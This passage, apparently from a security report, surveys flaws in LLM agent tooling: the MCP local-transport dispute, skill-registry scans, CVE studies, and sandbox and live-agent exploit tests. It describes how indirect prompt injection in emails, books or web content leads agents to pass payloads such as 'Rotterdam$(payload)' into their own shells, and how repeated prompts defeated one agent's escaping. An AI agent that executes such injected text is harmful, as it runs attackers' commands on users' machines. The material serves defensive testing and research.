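OX reports that the behaviour is present across more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. These figures measure how widely the behaviour has spread, but they are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. If only administrators can edit the firm's configuration, the flaw does not give outsiders access. OX's attacks on real products are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms and found that visiting a malicious website was enough to make Windsurf, a programming tool, run commands on the user's machine.

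Sources differ on the number of resulting CVEs. OX documented ten across products such as LiteLLM, Flowise and Windsurf, while Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, a critical blog post, reports more than 14. Both counts cover products built on MCP. The underlying design has no CVE of its own because Anthropic does not regard it as a vulnerability.

There are good arguments for Anthropic's position. According to Patch Day Alert's summary, the security company ARMO says that STDIO is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which developers use every day to fetch other people's code. ARMO advises teams to treat MCP servers as they treat npm packages. Moreover, a local transport exists to start programs, and an SDK has no way to identify a hostile command from its text. The command `python` can start a mail server or malware, so a list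 of approved programs would stop very little. Unlike the SDK's developers, the application's developers know whether a command comes from an administrator or a stranger.

Patch Day Alert accepts that ARMO's point is "technically substantive" but considers it "practically irrelevant". On this view, the dispute is about whether designers bear some responsibility if they make unchecked execution the default and then see the same flaw appear in product after product. The repetition is good evidence for OX's side. One vulnerable product may only reflect careless developers, but when many separate teams make the same mistake with the same kit, the kit is probably part of the cause. Changing the kit could also protect products whose developers don't know about the problem. Patch Day Alert reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety group agreed that the flaw was systemic.

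ARMO's comparison with `npm install` fits an engineer who picks a server and installs it on her own laptop. It does not fit a web platform that accepts the command from its users, because few developers would knowingly let strangers run `npm install` on a company machine. Some apparently did not realise that an MCP settings form could give strangers the same kind of access.

Anthropic's argument is strong against any demand that it repair other companies' products, because a protocol's author cannot be responsible for every use of the protocol. Google applies the same principle when it rejects reports about developers who pass unchecked input to its libraries. The argument is considerably weaker against a request for a safer default, because a protocol's author can be responsible for the default. For example, before starting a local server, an SDK could require the developer to add a line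 confirming that the command comes from a trusted source. Careless developers would add the line without thinking, so some vulnerable products would remain, but other developers would learn of the danger before release.

It is also unclear who owns that default. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. Unless the shared code changes, the maker of each affected product has to write its own fix.

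### Flaws that no party accepts

Suppose the travel firm's testers find that the registration page runs any command they type. The MCP side can answer that STDIO is behaving as expected, and the AI company can point out that its model was not involved in the attack. Both would be right, so the firm would have to repair the page itself. Software composition analysis would not have found the flaw, because the SDK has no CVE to match.

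Responsibility for indirect prompt injection can be harder to assign, because every part may work as its author intended. OpenAI's safety programme covers the hijacking of OpenAI's own agents but does not list agents that customers build on a rented model. If a hostile email leads the travel agent to run a damaging shell command, only the firm can remove the agent's shell access or require approval before each command.

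There may also be no programme that accepts reports of lookalike packages, which attackers publish under names close to those of trusted packages. Google generally gives no reward for these reports unless the lookalikes compromise packages that Google itself distributes. If a developer at the travel firm mistypes a name and installs a lookalike, the owner of the genuine package may have nothing to fix.

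When one company reuses another's code, there may also be nobody responsible for fixing a flaw in the copy. Google built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how vulnerabilities that its author had reported to Windsurf in May 2025 reappeared in Antigravity that November. The original report went to the right company, but it did not protect users of the licensed copy. The travel firm runs the same risk on a smaller scale with its copied prompt template.

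Microsoft's 2025 policy offers operators a way to handle such cases, because it considers the harm first and who wrote the faulty part later. The travel firm could write its own scope the same way, asking testers to report anything that lets an outsider misuse the agent, whoever wrote the part responsible. The scope could also include what its suppliers exclude, such as unreliable injections, changes that an employee approves, and insecure settings. The firm can then report flaws in supplied parts to their authors. OpenAI has a policy for doing this with flaws it finds in the outside software it uses.

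Many of these findings will never appear in a public database, because OpenAI generally reserves CVE numbers for software it distributes and does not assign them to flaws on its own servers. A researcher could therefore find a serious flaw in a hosted agent, collect a reward and see the flaw fixed without any CVE entry.

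## What advisories and automated scans find

There is often a public record of flaws in software that people download. When somebody reports a flaw, GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, may publish a security advisory that lists the affected package and versions, the severity, any fixed version, and the type of weakness. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of mistakes that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Researchers can use CWE numbers to count how often developers make each kind of mistake, whereas a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product.

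### Old mistakes in new packages

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) looked for security advisories on software connected with language models. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 on 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, they judged that 33 of the packages, with 35 of the advisories, had little or nothing to do with language models. Their counts of weakness types still include those 35 advisories.

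The most common label was code injection (24 advisories), in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. Command injection had 22 under its general label and 19 under a second label for operating system commands. Another 22 concerned unsafe deserialisation, in which a program carelessly turns stored data back into working objects, so a crafted file can run code as it loads. Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type specific to language models.

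That finding depends partly on the labels. An advisory records the defect in the code, but has no field for the model's part in the attack. For example, a flaw in the library spacy-llm lets an attacker run code through a prompt template, and its advisory has the ordinary code-injection label. The label is correct, but a tester who reads only the label won't learn that the attack comes through a template. The travel firm copied its own template from a stranger, and its developers may well consider it harmless text.

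About one in five of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. An operator that uses one of the affected packages can't upgrade to a fixed version, so it has to remove the package, switch off the vulnerable function or keep outsiders' input away from it.

### What "44% supply chain" means

To study how attacks reach these flaws, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out the unrelated packages. They gave each advisory one or more categories from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, which is separate from its Top 10 for agents. Before discussing their differences, the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They labelled 44 advisories "Supply Chain", 20 "Excessive Agency", meaning that a model has more power than is safe, and 18 "Prompt Injection". They gave 37 advisories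 more than one category.

Shifat and colleagues chose the label for these 44 by looking at the package's role and at how an attack would proceed. The label does not require that attackers tampered with the package or that it inherited a flaw from an underlying library. The weaknesses that most often accompany it are operating system command injection (nine cases) and missing authentication (six), which are typically mistakes by a package's own developers. They illustrate the category with spacy-llm, whose flaw is in its own code.

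As with the itinerary skill's script, the classification depends on whose point of view is used. The spacy-llm flaw is a bug in the maintainers' own code, but it is a supply-chain flaw for any firm whose agent imports the library and has to wait for their fix. For the travel firm, all 100 advisories describe supply-chain flaws, because it wrote none of the packages.

An operator can't use the 44% to decide how to divide testing days between the components it builds and those it takes from others. Public advisories don't cover private code such as `book_trip`, so if a firm publishes no software, all the advisories that apply to it are for third-party components.

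The combinations of labels are more useful. In seven advisories, prompt injection occurs together with excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output. In one, an attacker's text influences the arguments of a tool call, and the system passes them without proper checks to a function that executes commands. The package's maintainers are responsible for the missing check, but the operator often decides what the agent may do with the tool. Software composition analysis would flag the package by its version number, but the operator would still have to work out whether an attacker's text could reach that function through its own agent.

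### Twenty-four flaws in MCP software

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, built a smaller collection for MCP alone. Their search of the CVE database up to February 2026 returned 119 records, many of them irrelevant because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging and industrial control. Of the 24 they kept, 11 affect servers, eight clients and five software development kits. Command injection, path traversal (escaping from a permitted folder) and remote code execution account for 16, and 18 involve input the software fails to check properly.

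Three of the records concern mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. In one, CVE-2025-68144, tools such as `git_diff` passed their arguments to Git's command line unchecked, so an attacker could add an extra option or command. The attacker didn't need access to the server, because indirect prompt injection could supply the harmful argument. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17. The travel firm's developers could make the same mistake in `book_trip`.

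A flaw in the code generator Orval can do harm before an agent exists. Orval produces MCP code from a written description of a web service, which often comes from another company. Before version 7.18.0, it copied part of the description into its output without making it safe, so a malicious description could run commands on the developer's machine. Testers who examine only the finished agent would miss this attack.

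The attack can also come from the server. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, cites CVE-2025-6514 as a command injection flaw in mcp-remote that can be exploited when the program connects to an untrusted server. This program links a local MCP client to a remote server. If the travel firm used a vulnerable version to reach its mail server, the server's developer, or anyone who had broken into it, might be able to run commands on the firm's machine. Testing the mail server's features would not reveal the flaw, because it is in the program that connects to the server.

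He et al. cite a report that calls the mcp-remote flaw critical, and they also describe CVE-2025-49596 in Anthropic's MCP Inspector as critical, but neither is among their 24 records. This contradicts their claim to have kept all the high-severity cases they knew of from public advisories, and two omissions matter in a collection this small.

The collection's dates are also too imprecise to show a trend. Twenty of the records give only a year, and the researchers' software dates these to 1 January. The researchers discount an apparent peak in January 2025 for this reason, but describe seven entries in January 2026 as a burst, even though their own figures show that at least six of those seven have no known month either. They rate 21 of the 24 flaws critical or high, but warn against comparing this with software in general, because people probably take more trouble to report serious flaws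 than minor ones.

He and colleagues trace the flaws to a lack of security requirements in the MCP specification, rather than to isolated mistakes by developers. If they are right, OX Security has a stronger case in the dispute over MCP's local transport. They attribute only three of the 24 flaws directly to gaps in the protocol, but argue that a vague specification encourages unsafe defaults, which lead to the other mistakes. That is plausible, but command injection was common long before MCP and is also among the leading weaknesses in the broader set of GitHub advisories. A stricter specification would probably prevent some of these flaws, though it isn't possible to tell from the 24 records how many.

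### A quarter of all skills

Advisories cover only reported flaws. A scanner can apply the same rules to every component in a registry, including those nobody has examined.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, deleted skills, very short ones and those not in English. One program searched each skill's instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. Another, LLM Guard, looked for signs such as hidden text or phrases typical of prompt injection. If either program found something, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the whole skill and gave a verdict. The two programs selected 12,847 skills for this review, and the final count was 8,126, or 26.1% of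 the 31,132.

The paper calls all of these skills vulnerable, using the word for malicious code, carelessness and merely risky habits. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, have only low-severity patterns. These skills ask for more permissions than they need, or don't specify which version of a package to install, so any later release is installed automatically. These are bad habits, but an attacker can't necessarily exploit them. Another 8.1% of the total have medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address.

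The remaining 5.2% have high-severity patterns, such as collecting passwords or disguising code. Liu and colleagues say these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but when they manually reviewed the 87 skills with the highest risk, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

To validate the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 to be vulnerable. The detector found 52 of these and wrongly flagged eight others. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that the researchers judged vulnerable, was 86.7%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable skills that it found, was 82.5%. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so correcting for them barely changes the overall rate. Liu and colleagues estimate the true rate at between 23% and 30%.

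The scan was careful for its size, but the researchers labelled skills using the same 14 patterns as the detector. The precision figure therefore shows that a person agreed the pattern was present, not that an attacker could exploit it. In a pilot test of 25 skills the detector had flagged with high confidence, 72% behaved in an exploitable way. The rate among all 8,126 flagged skills is probably lower, since half of them show nothing worse than poor practice.

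Some skills also need to do things that look suspicious. In a categorised sample, the detector flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills, but when the authors reviewed 60 of those flagged, about two-thirds were doing what such tools normally do. For example, a skill that searches for leaked passwords has to read files that might contain them.

The skills scan has its own "supply chain" category, which covers 7.4% of skills and includes unspecified package versions, scripts fetched from outside addresses and disguised code. This figure is not comparable to the 44% from the GitHub advisories, because in that study the label mostly describes how a flawed package reaches its users, while in the scan it mostly describes what a skill brings in from elsewhere.

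### Four very different figures for MCP servers

Studies of MCP servers vary widely in method. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 servers, using static analysis and a hybrid pipeline, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). It used two static analysers, CodeQL and Joern, and ran a Cisco scanner on some of the code.

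*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited live servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a white paper for which the security vendor Noma checked hundreds of popular servers and skills for risky capabilities.

| Study | What it counts | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Vulnerable servers | 7.2% |
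| Kumar and colleagues | Servers with at least one alert for a known weakness type | 86.0% |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers without OAuth, a standard way of controlling access | 91.8% |
| Help Net Security on Noma | Servers that open the agent to code execution | About 25% |

Liu and colleagues cite the 7.2% figure from early research on MCP, apparently Hasan's study. They also cite a rate of 5.5% for tool poisoning.

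Noma's figure counts risky capabilities rather than flaws. The most common risk in its analysis is the ability to change data, which an agent needs in order to book travel, so `book_trip` would count as risky even if its code were perfect. The figure is useful for deciding which tools need a human's approval.

A missing OAuth layer is closer to a flaw, though a server may control access in some other way. More alarmingly, *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools that offered shell execution with no access controls. These server populations are also unstable, as 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements about 72 hours apart. The sample would not include a server that runs only on the firm's own machine.

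The 86% in Kumar and colleagues' study is hard to interpret. The tools produced 15,962 alerts, an average of 84 for each affected server, and the paper gives no precision figure for them. The researchers drafted 54 of their search queries with a language model and revised them until they ran reliably, which does not show that the matches are real flaws. The most common alert, at 30%, was missing authorisation, which is difficult to judge from source code. For example, a server that only a program on the same machine can start may not need a login. The researchers report that they sent maintainers working exploits with their findings, but they do not say how many alerts they confirmed this way.

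Their risk ratings should be read with similar care. About two-thirds of the affected servers are rated "High" or "Very High". But the scale runs from the lowest-scoring server in the sample to the highest, so a server's rating depends partly on which others the researchers included. The researchers also associate prompt injection with a weakness in which a program uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf, but their scoring gives that weakness only 5 points out of 100. They acknowledge that its true risk depends on what the server can reach.

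The gap between 7.2% and 86% is probably due more to differences between the detectors than to differences between the servers. Popular servers may also contain more code, which gives an analyser more to match. Without results from both detectors on the same servers, the travel firm shouldn't treat either figure as the probability that its mail server is vulnerable.

A percentage of all servers also doesn't reflect what people actually use, because it gives an abandoned project the same weight as a server that thousands of companies rely on. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six marketplaces and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

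### Known flaws in dependencies

Another way to scan a project is to check the packages it declares. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. The study covered models such as StarCoder, not agents. Thirty-three repositories had a file listing their dependencies, and 25 of those files (75.8%) named or allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability.

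Some files name an exact version of a package, and 19.8% of those entries were vulnerable. Others accept a range of versions. The researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, which gave 28.5%, but an installer normally picks the newest version in the range, which may already contain the fix. The researchers also note that a project may never use the faulty part of a package, and they claim to measure potential exposure, not whether an attack would work.

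The result does not apply well to the travel agent. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities in the study. The firm rents its model, so it may have no reason to install TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The most common type of vulnerability in the study is denial of service, which makes a program crash or stall.

In the study, half of the vulnerabilities took more than 56 months to become public after they first appeared in a package. If software composition analysis finds nothing in the firm's packages, that means only that no one has yet published a flaw in those versions. MCP dates from November 2024, so if flaws in MCP servers take similarly long to become public, most of those in today's code are not yet in any database.

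### Where nobody has looked

The number of advisories on a package depends on how many people examine it as well as on the quality of its code. TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities that Liu, Hu and colleagues recorded for 2021. In the MCP collection, five of the 24 records concern two prominent projects, Anthropic's Git server and the official TypeScript kit. If the travel firm finds no advisories for its mail server, the code may be sound, or researchers may not have examined it.

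Scanners reduce this bias because they apply the same rules to popular and obscure components. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that their detector flagged 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. Both rates are well above the 26.1% for the whole collection, so they must cover only a subset of the skills, and the comparison needs caution. But if the pattern is real, popular components attract more advisories and contain fewer flaws. A firm that ranked its components by number of advisories might then test the best-maintained ones first.

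Scans also miss some skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared before the analysis. They suspect that a disproportionate share of these were malicious, because platforms and users remove malicious skills when they discover them.

The firm can also run the same kinds of tools on its private code. Scanning `book_trip`, the orchestration code, the itinerary skill and the mail server's source (where available) with one static analyser would at least let it compare its own code with its suppliers' under the same rules. Its testers can also use the published weakness types to decide what to look for first, especially places where text from the model ends up in a command. As with any static analysis, they will then have to run the code to find out which alerts matter.

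## Which flaws an agent can actually reach

A scanner alert matters only if an attacker's text can reach the faulty code through the agent. Li and colleagues tested this on ClawHub, the registry from which the travel firm took its itinerary skill. They scanned all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026 and reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. They then attacked samples of the flagged skills to see which flaws they could exploit in practice. They looked only for mistakes by well-meaning authors, not for malicious skills.

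### Two places where the payload can run

In the study, the victim has installed a skill from an honest author and runs it through an agent that can use a command shell. The attacker can use only indirect prompt injection. They can't change the skill, the registry, the model or the user's request, but they can read the skill's published code and tailor the injected text to it.

Li and colleagues count a skill as flawed if the agent's input can reach a sink without passing through an effective sanitiser. A sink is a dangerous operation, such as Python's `os.system`, which runs a string as a shell command, or `eval`, which runs it as Python code. A sanitiser is a check on the input before it reaches the sink, such as a rule that accepts only cities from a fixed list. For a vulnerable dependency, the sink is the faulty function described in the security advisory.

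A flow like this isn't enough to attack the skill, because the agent decides what the skill receives. A hostile email might give a destination as `Rotterdam$(payload)`, where "payload" stands for the attacker's command. If the agent copies that destination into a shell command, the agent's shell runs the payload before the skill starts. The researchers call this the agent-shell path.

The skill-sink path needs a mistake in the script. Suppose the agent starts the itinerary script without a shell, so the script receives `Rotterdam$(payload)` as ordinary characters. If the script pastes those characters into a longer string and passes that string to `os.system`, the call opens a shell, which runs the payload.

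A tester could easily mistake a flaw in a skill's code for one that an agent can reach. One travel skill on ClawHub, which the registry holds in four near-identical copies, has a script that puts unchecked arguments, such as city names, into `os.system` calls in nine places. The skill also keeps login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on disk. But the commands in its `SKILL.md` run other scripts directly, bypassing the faulty one. When the researchers attacked the skill through a live agent, the agent's own shell ran the payload before any of the skill's code ran. An alert about the nine calls would be accurate, but fixing them would not have stopped that attack.

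### Outdated packages

Li and colleagues used software composition analysis to look for known flaws in the dependencies of the 3,188 skills with a suitable list of packages. About half of these, 1,555, depend on at least one package version with a known vulnerability. They make up only 3.2% of the registry, because most skills don't declare any dependencies.

In 1,217 of the 1,555 skills (78.3%), at least one of the vulnerabilities was already public when the author published the skill. The median age of these public vulnerabilities was 676 days, and a fixed version nearly always existed. By contrast, earlier research on npm, the main JavaScript registry, found that 93% of vulnerabilities had entered projects before anyone disclosed them. The 78.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the scanner chose a version wherever the author had not named an exact one. If only exact versions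 chosen by authors count, 57.1% of the affected skills were vulnerable at publication. Even so, a check on the day of installation would catch many of these flaws.

Waiting for authors to fix these flaws is less promising. Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new release, but authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could recheck.

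### Copied mistakes

Most of the outdated Python versions come from careless use of `pip freeze`, a command that lists every Python package in an environment, whether or not a particular program needs it. Five authors who saved such lists in their skills account for 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable entries with an exact version. One of them produced 1,092 of those entries by copying the same 127-line file into 40 skills. A raw count of alerts would therefore mostly measure how often one person reused a file.

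People copy whole skills as well. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills, about a fifth of which include copies by different authors. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, searched for looser matches among 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, another marketplace. Their detector compares the descriptive header, the instructions and the code separately. It found at least one clone for 66.8% of the skills, and 95.3% of the clone pairs linked different authors. That share is much higher than the fifth Li and colleagues found, partly because the detector accepts heavier rewriting and partly because the researchers counted pairs instead of groups, and a single group of 100 similar skills contains 4,950 pairs.

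Some copied skills are hard to recognise. In one case, someone copied a skill for testing web access controls, replaced the main file's 26 code blocks with links to 24 smaller files, and left the original author's name in the header. A tool that compares only code would find no similarity between the two main files.

Zhu and colleagues also started from 938 skills with security-relevant code and found 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern as the skill that led to them. These matches are leads for a reviewer to follow, since security-relevant code isn't necessarily vulnerable. They still matter to an operator because skills usually have no record of where their text came from. If the travel firm's testers find a flaw in the itinerary skill, they should search the firm's other skills for the same lines.

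### Mistakes in the authors' own scripts

Li and colleagues used static analysis to look for flaws in the Python and JavaScript that skill authors wrote themselves. The analysis flagged 848 skills with a possible flow from the agent's input to a sink that runs commands or code. One researcher read all of them and confirmed 315 (37.1%). Most of the others were mistakes in the analysis. In another 111, the data came from a source outside the threat model, such as a setting that only the operator controls.

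A second researcher labelled the same 848 skills independently, and the two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.645). They mostly disagreed about whether the agent or the operator sets a particular environment variable, a named value that a program reads from its surroundings. A firm that tests its own installation can settle this by checking its configuration.

The 315 is also a minimum. The first scan skipped two JavaScript file types, and the researchers later confirmed 32 more vulnerable skills in those files. A partial review of shell scripts added eight. The search did not cover other kinds of flaw, such as path traversal.

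Some of the confirmed flaws are part of the skill's design. One skill sends excerpts from an e-book to a model, prompts it to write a small program that finds the chapters, and runs that program with full access to Python. An attacker can hide an instruction in the book to make the model add malicious code to the program. If the program fails, the skill sends the error back to the model and tries again, up to three more times. In 81 flagged skills, `SKILL.md` contains instructions for the agent to pass text from the user or from outside sources to the vulnerable script.

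Of 264 confirmed skills that the researchers examined further, 46% read a secret and use the network in the same code, so one injected command could send the secret to an attacker.

The researchers also counted cases of two risks that ordinary package scanners don't cover. The first is a risky installation command in `SKILL.md`, which the agent reads whenever it uses the skill and may carry out. They estimate that 910 skills have such a command there, compared with about 40 that have one in an installation script, which the agent does not run automatically. The second is a script that prints a password or access key into the model's context, where a later prompt injection could extract it. They confirmed only 22 such leaks among 433 likely cases, though a sample of the less obvious cases suggests about 125 more.

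### What worked in the sandbox

Li and colleagues then tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using a harmless payload and fake credentials. The attack succeeded in 21 of the 22 cases that involved the author's own code, and in none of the 14 that involved a vulnerable dependency. The remaining four cases involved printed secrets, which leaked in three of them.

The dependency attacks failed, in eight cases because the skill never imported the package, never called the faulty function, or gave the agent no control over the argument that mattered. Three skills had an old version of the image library Pillow but didn't use the faulty function, and a fourth didn't use the faulty function of an XML library. In another case, the flagged version was a spare copy that only a different library used. The last flaw, in the web library aiohttp, was reachable, but only a remote client could trigger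 it.

The researchers chose the 22 cases to cover different kinds of flaw, so the score of 21 out of 22 doesn't apply to all 848 flagged skills. The manual review suggests that only about eight of 22 skills drawn at random would have had real flaws. The sandbox also delivered the payload straight to the skill, without a model in between that might have changed it. The test therefore shows that real flaws of this kind are usually easy to exploit once hostile text reaches the skill. Four of the skills had a defence, such as a restricted version of `eval`, and the researchers got past all four with crafted input.

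Fourteen dependency cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers also reviewed the whole registry. They found 1,555 skills with known vulnerabilities in their dependencies, which made 21,012 pairings of a skill with a vulnerability. Only 24% of these pairings concern a package that the skill imports when it runs. The rest concern development tools, test files, or packages that the skill's author declared but never used. Input from the agent could reach a vulnerable function in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%).

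Most of those 47 are not very alarming either. Three advisories account for 28 of them: a credential leak that needs a particular file on the user's machine, a crash, and an endless loop. Only five have a flaw that is more serious for an agent, such as remote code execution or path traversal. The researchers also checked the 36 skills that have both a vulnerable dependency and a confirmed flaw in the author's code. They found none in which an attacker could use the author's mistake to reach the dependency's flaw, and that mistake already let the attacker run code.

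### A live agent and its shell

In their most realistic test, Li and colleagues ran a random sample of 200 of the flagged skills through an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They planted the payload in content the agent would read, sometimes with an added instruction to pass the value on unchanged. The payload ran for 97 of the 200 skills. In 95 of these cases, the agent had copied the attacker's substitution into its own command line, so its shell ran the payload before the skill started. The manual review had cleared 56 of the 97 skills, further evidence that their code wasn't the cause.

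The researchers confirmed this with a paired control, running all 97 skills again in the same container with and without the agent's shell. In place of the shell, the agent had a tool that passes a program's name and a list of arguments straight to the operating system, so nothing expands a command substitution on the way. The payload ran for 92 of the 97 skills with the shell (94.8%) and for 10 without it (10.3%). All ten had confirmed flaws in their own scripts, so the payload reached the skill's own flaw in 5% of the original 200 skills. The true share may be higher, since another 18 skills got as far as the sink but lacked a package they needed to run.

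The replacement stopped almost 90% of the attacks, even though nobody had fixed the skills themselves. The travel firm could make the same change to its own agent, but skills that rely on shell features, such as sending one program's output into another, would need rewriting.

The model gave some protection, but not consistently. In a pilot with 18 skills, it tidied up natural-language values such as city names, and the payload failed in all nine trials with such values unless the hostile text included an explicit instruction. It passed web addresses and dates through unchanged. The larger GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code.

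These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test on MCP servers with the newer GPT-5.4. It scanned 39,884 repositories for flows from tool arguments to dangerous operations, then had a model write and revise prompts until an agent triggered the flaw with a visible effect. This confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the server developers' own code. With one server, the agent kept escaping the quotation marks and semicolons the attack needed. The attack succeeded in the eighth round, after the prompt presented the argument as text that must not change.

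In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues tested five models as the agent on 130 vulnerable servers. Attacks written by the best attack-writing model succeeded on 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model was the agent. This suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on its choice of model for protection. However, the attacker in this study is stronger than a stranger who sends one email, because they can type requests to the agent directly and learn after each attempt what happened inside the server. A real attacker could gain some of that advantage by practising on their own copy of an open-source server.

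Attackers also seem to usually reach MCP servers through arguments that a model fills in. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 known server flaws, of which 40 are triggered when the agent calls a tool and 13 when the tool is registered.

The firm's testers can repeat the live test with the model the firm uses. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a suitable method. It runs each skill in a container with only the permissions the skill needs, and puts payloads only in material the skill is meant to read, such as support tickets and web pages. It redirects network traffic to local stand-ins. It counts an attack only if the attack leaves an effect that testers can verify without relying on the agent's report.

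### What a hundred alerts are worth

A reviewer can use the ClawHub results to decide which alerts to read first. The table shows these results per 100 flagged skills of each kind.

| Out of 100 flagged skills | Author's own code | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm a path from the agent's input to the flaw | 37 | 3 |
| The path leads to a more serious kind of flaw | 37 | Fewer than 1 |
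| A live agent triggers the skill's own flaw | 5 | Not tested |

A reviewer would need to read about three own-code alerts to find one real flaw, compared with about 33 dependency alerts. With time for 100 alerts, the reviewer would find about 37 flaws by reading only own-code alerts, and about 20 by dividing the time equally between the two kinds.

The two scans are not fully comparable, because the own-code scan looked only for flaws that let an attacker run commands or code, while the dependency scan covered every published vulnerability, including many that merely crash a program. In the live test, most confirmed flaws in authors' code did not trigger when one particular agent used the skill. Some of the three dependency flaws might also fail to trigger, but nobody tested them with a live agent. The rates also come from only one registry. Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of the skills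 on two other marketplaces, but they counted suspicious patterns and did not measure what an agent could reach.

For the travel firm, both columns of the table describe third-party components, so the result is no reason to ignore downloads. The study includes no code written by operators, so it can't show whether such code is safer than a skill. It does test one choice the operator makes, which is whether the agent runs commands through a shell. In the live test, that choice mattered more than the flaws in the skills.

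In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) analysed 67 repositories of agent programs, which are somewhat closer to operators' code. The analysis found 23,866 security-sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and for 41% of them it found evidence that an outside value might influence the operation. Of the 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because a guard was in place. This is nearly the reverse of the 21 successes in 22 sandbox cases, but neither set is a random sample, and Cui's paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Established agent projects may check their inputs more carefully than people who publish skills do. The results are at least a reason not to assume that attacks on other agent code would succeed as often as attacks on skills.

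### How far to trust "not reachable"

Studies of ordinary software also find that many dependency alerts are irrelevant. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked 113 alerts in 16 open-source projects and found that nine were real. When they discarded the alerts whose vulnerable functions the projects never used, 42 remained, including all nine. *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018), a study of Java libraries used at the software company SAP, found that about 20% of the dependencies with a known vulnerability were never deployed.

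The share of reachable flaws varies widely, however. In a test of 12 projects written in Go, Zhou and colleagues found that 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities, about a quarter, were reachable. They could automate this test because Go's vulnerability database names the faulty functions in a form that programs can read. Most advisories for other languages don't, so a person has to identify the faulty functions from the text and the code.

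The variation between individual flaws is even larger. *PyCG* (2021), which presents a tool that maps which Python functions call which, found that 42 of 106 projects called a vulnerable function in the package PyYAML, while none of 76 projects called the one in another package, Paramiko. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) found that six of 36 vulnerabilities were reachable, all in the same dependency. The travel firm therefore shouldn't treat 3% as the chance that a particular alert matters. An alert about a function that the skill uses to read every incoming file deserves attention whatever the average is.

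A tool may also wrongly mark a flaw as unreachable. *SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021) reported 83.3% accuracy for a tool that checks whether JavaScript projects reach vulnerable code. But *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports that the same tool missed nearly half of the cases that a manual check had found reachable.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used static analysis to map the function calls in two Python programs, asciinema and Sublist3r, and ran the programs to see which functions were actually used. The analysis found no route to 123 functions in asciinema, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Python programs often pass functions and objects as values, and the analysis missed many calls made that way. Just four missing links in the asciinema call map explain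 50 of the 113 errors. All five security findings that the analysis had dismissed in asciinema were in functions that ran.

The researchers picked these two programs from cases where the analysis disagreed with an existing hand-made map, so the error rates don't describe Python software in general. The fact that a function runs also doesn't prove that an attacker can control its input. But the result is a good reason not to let a tool close security alerts automatically.

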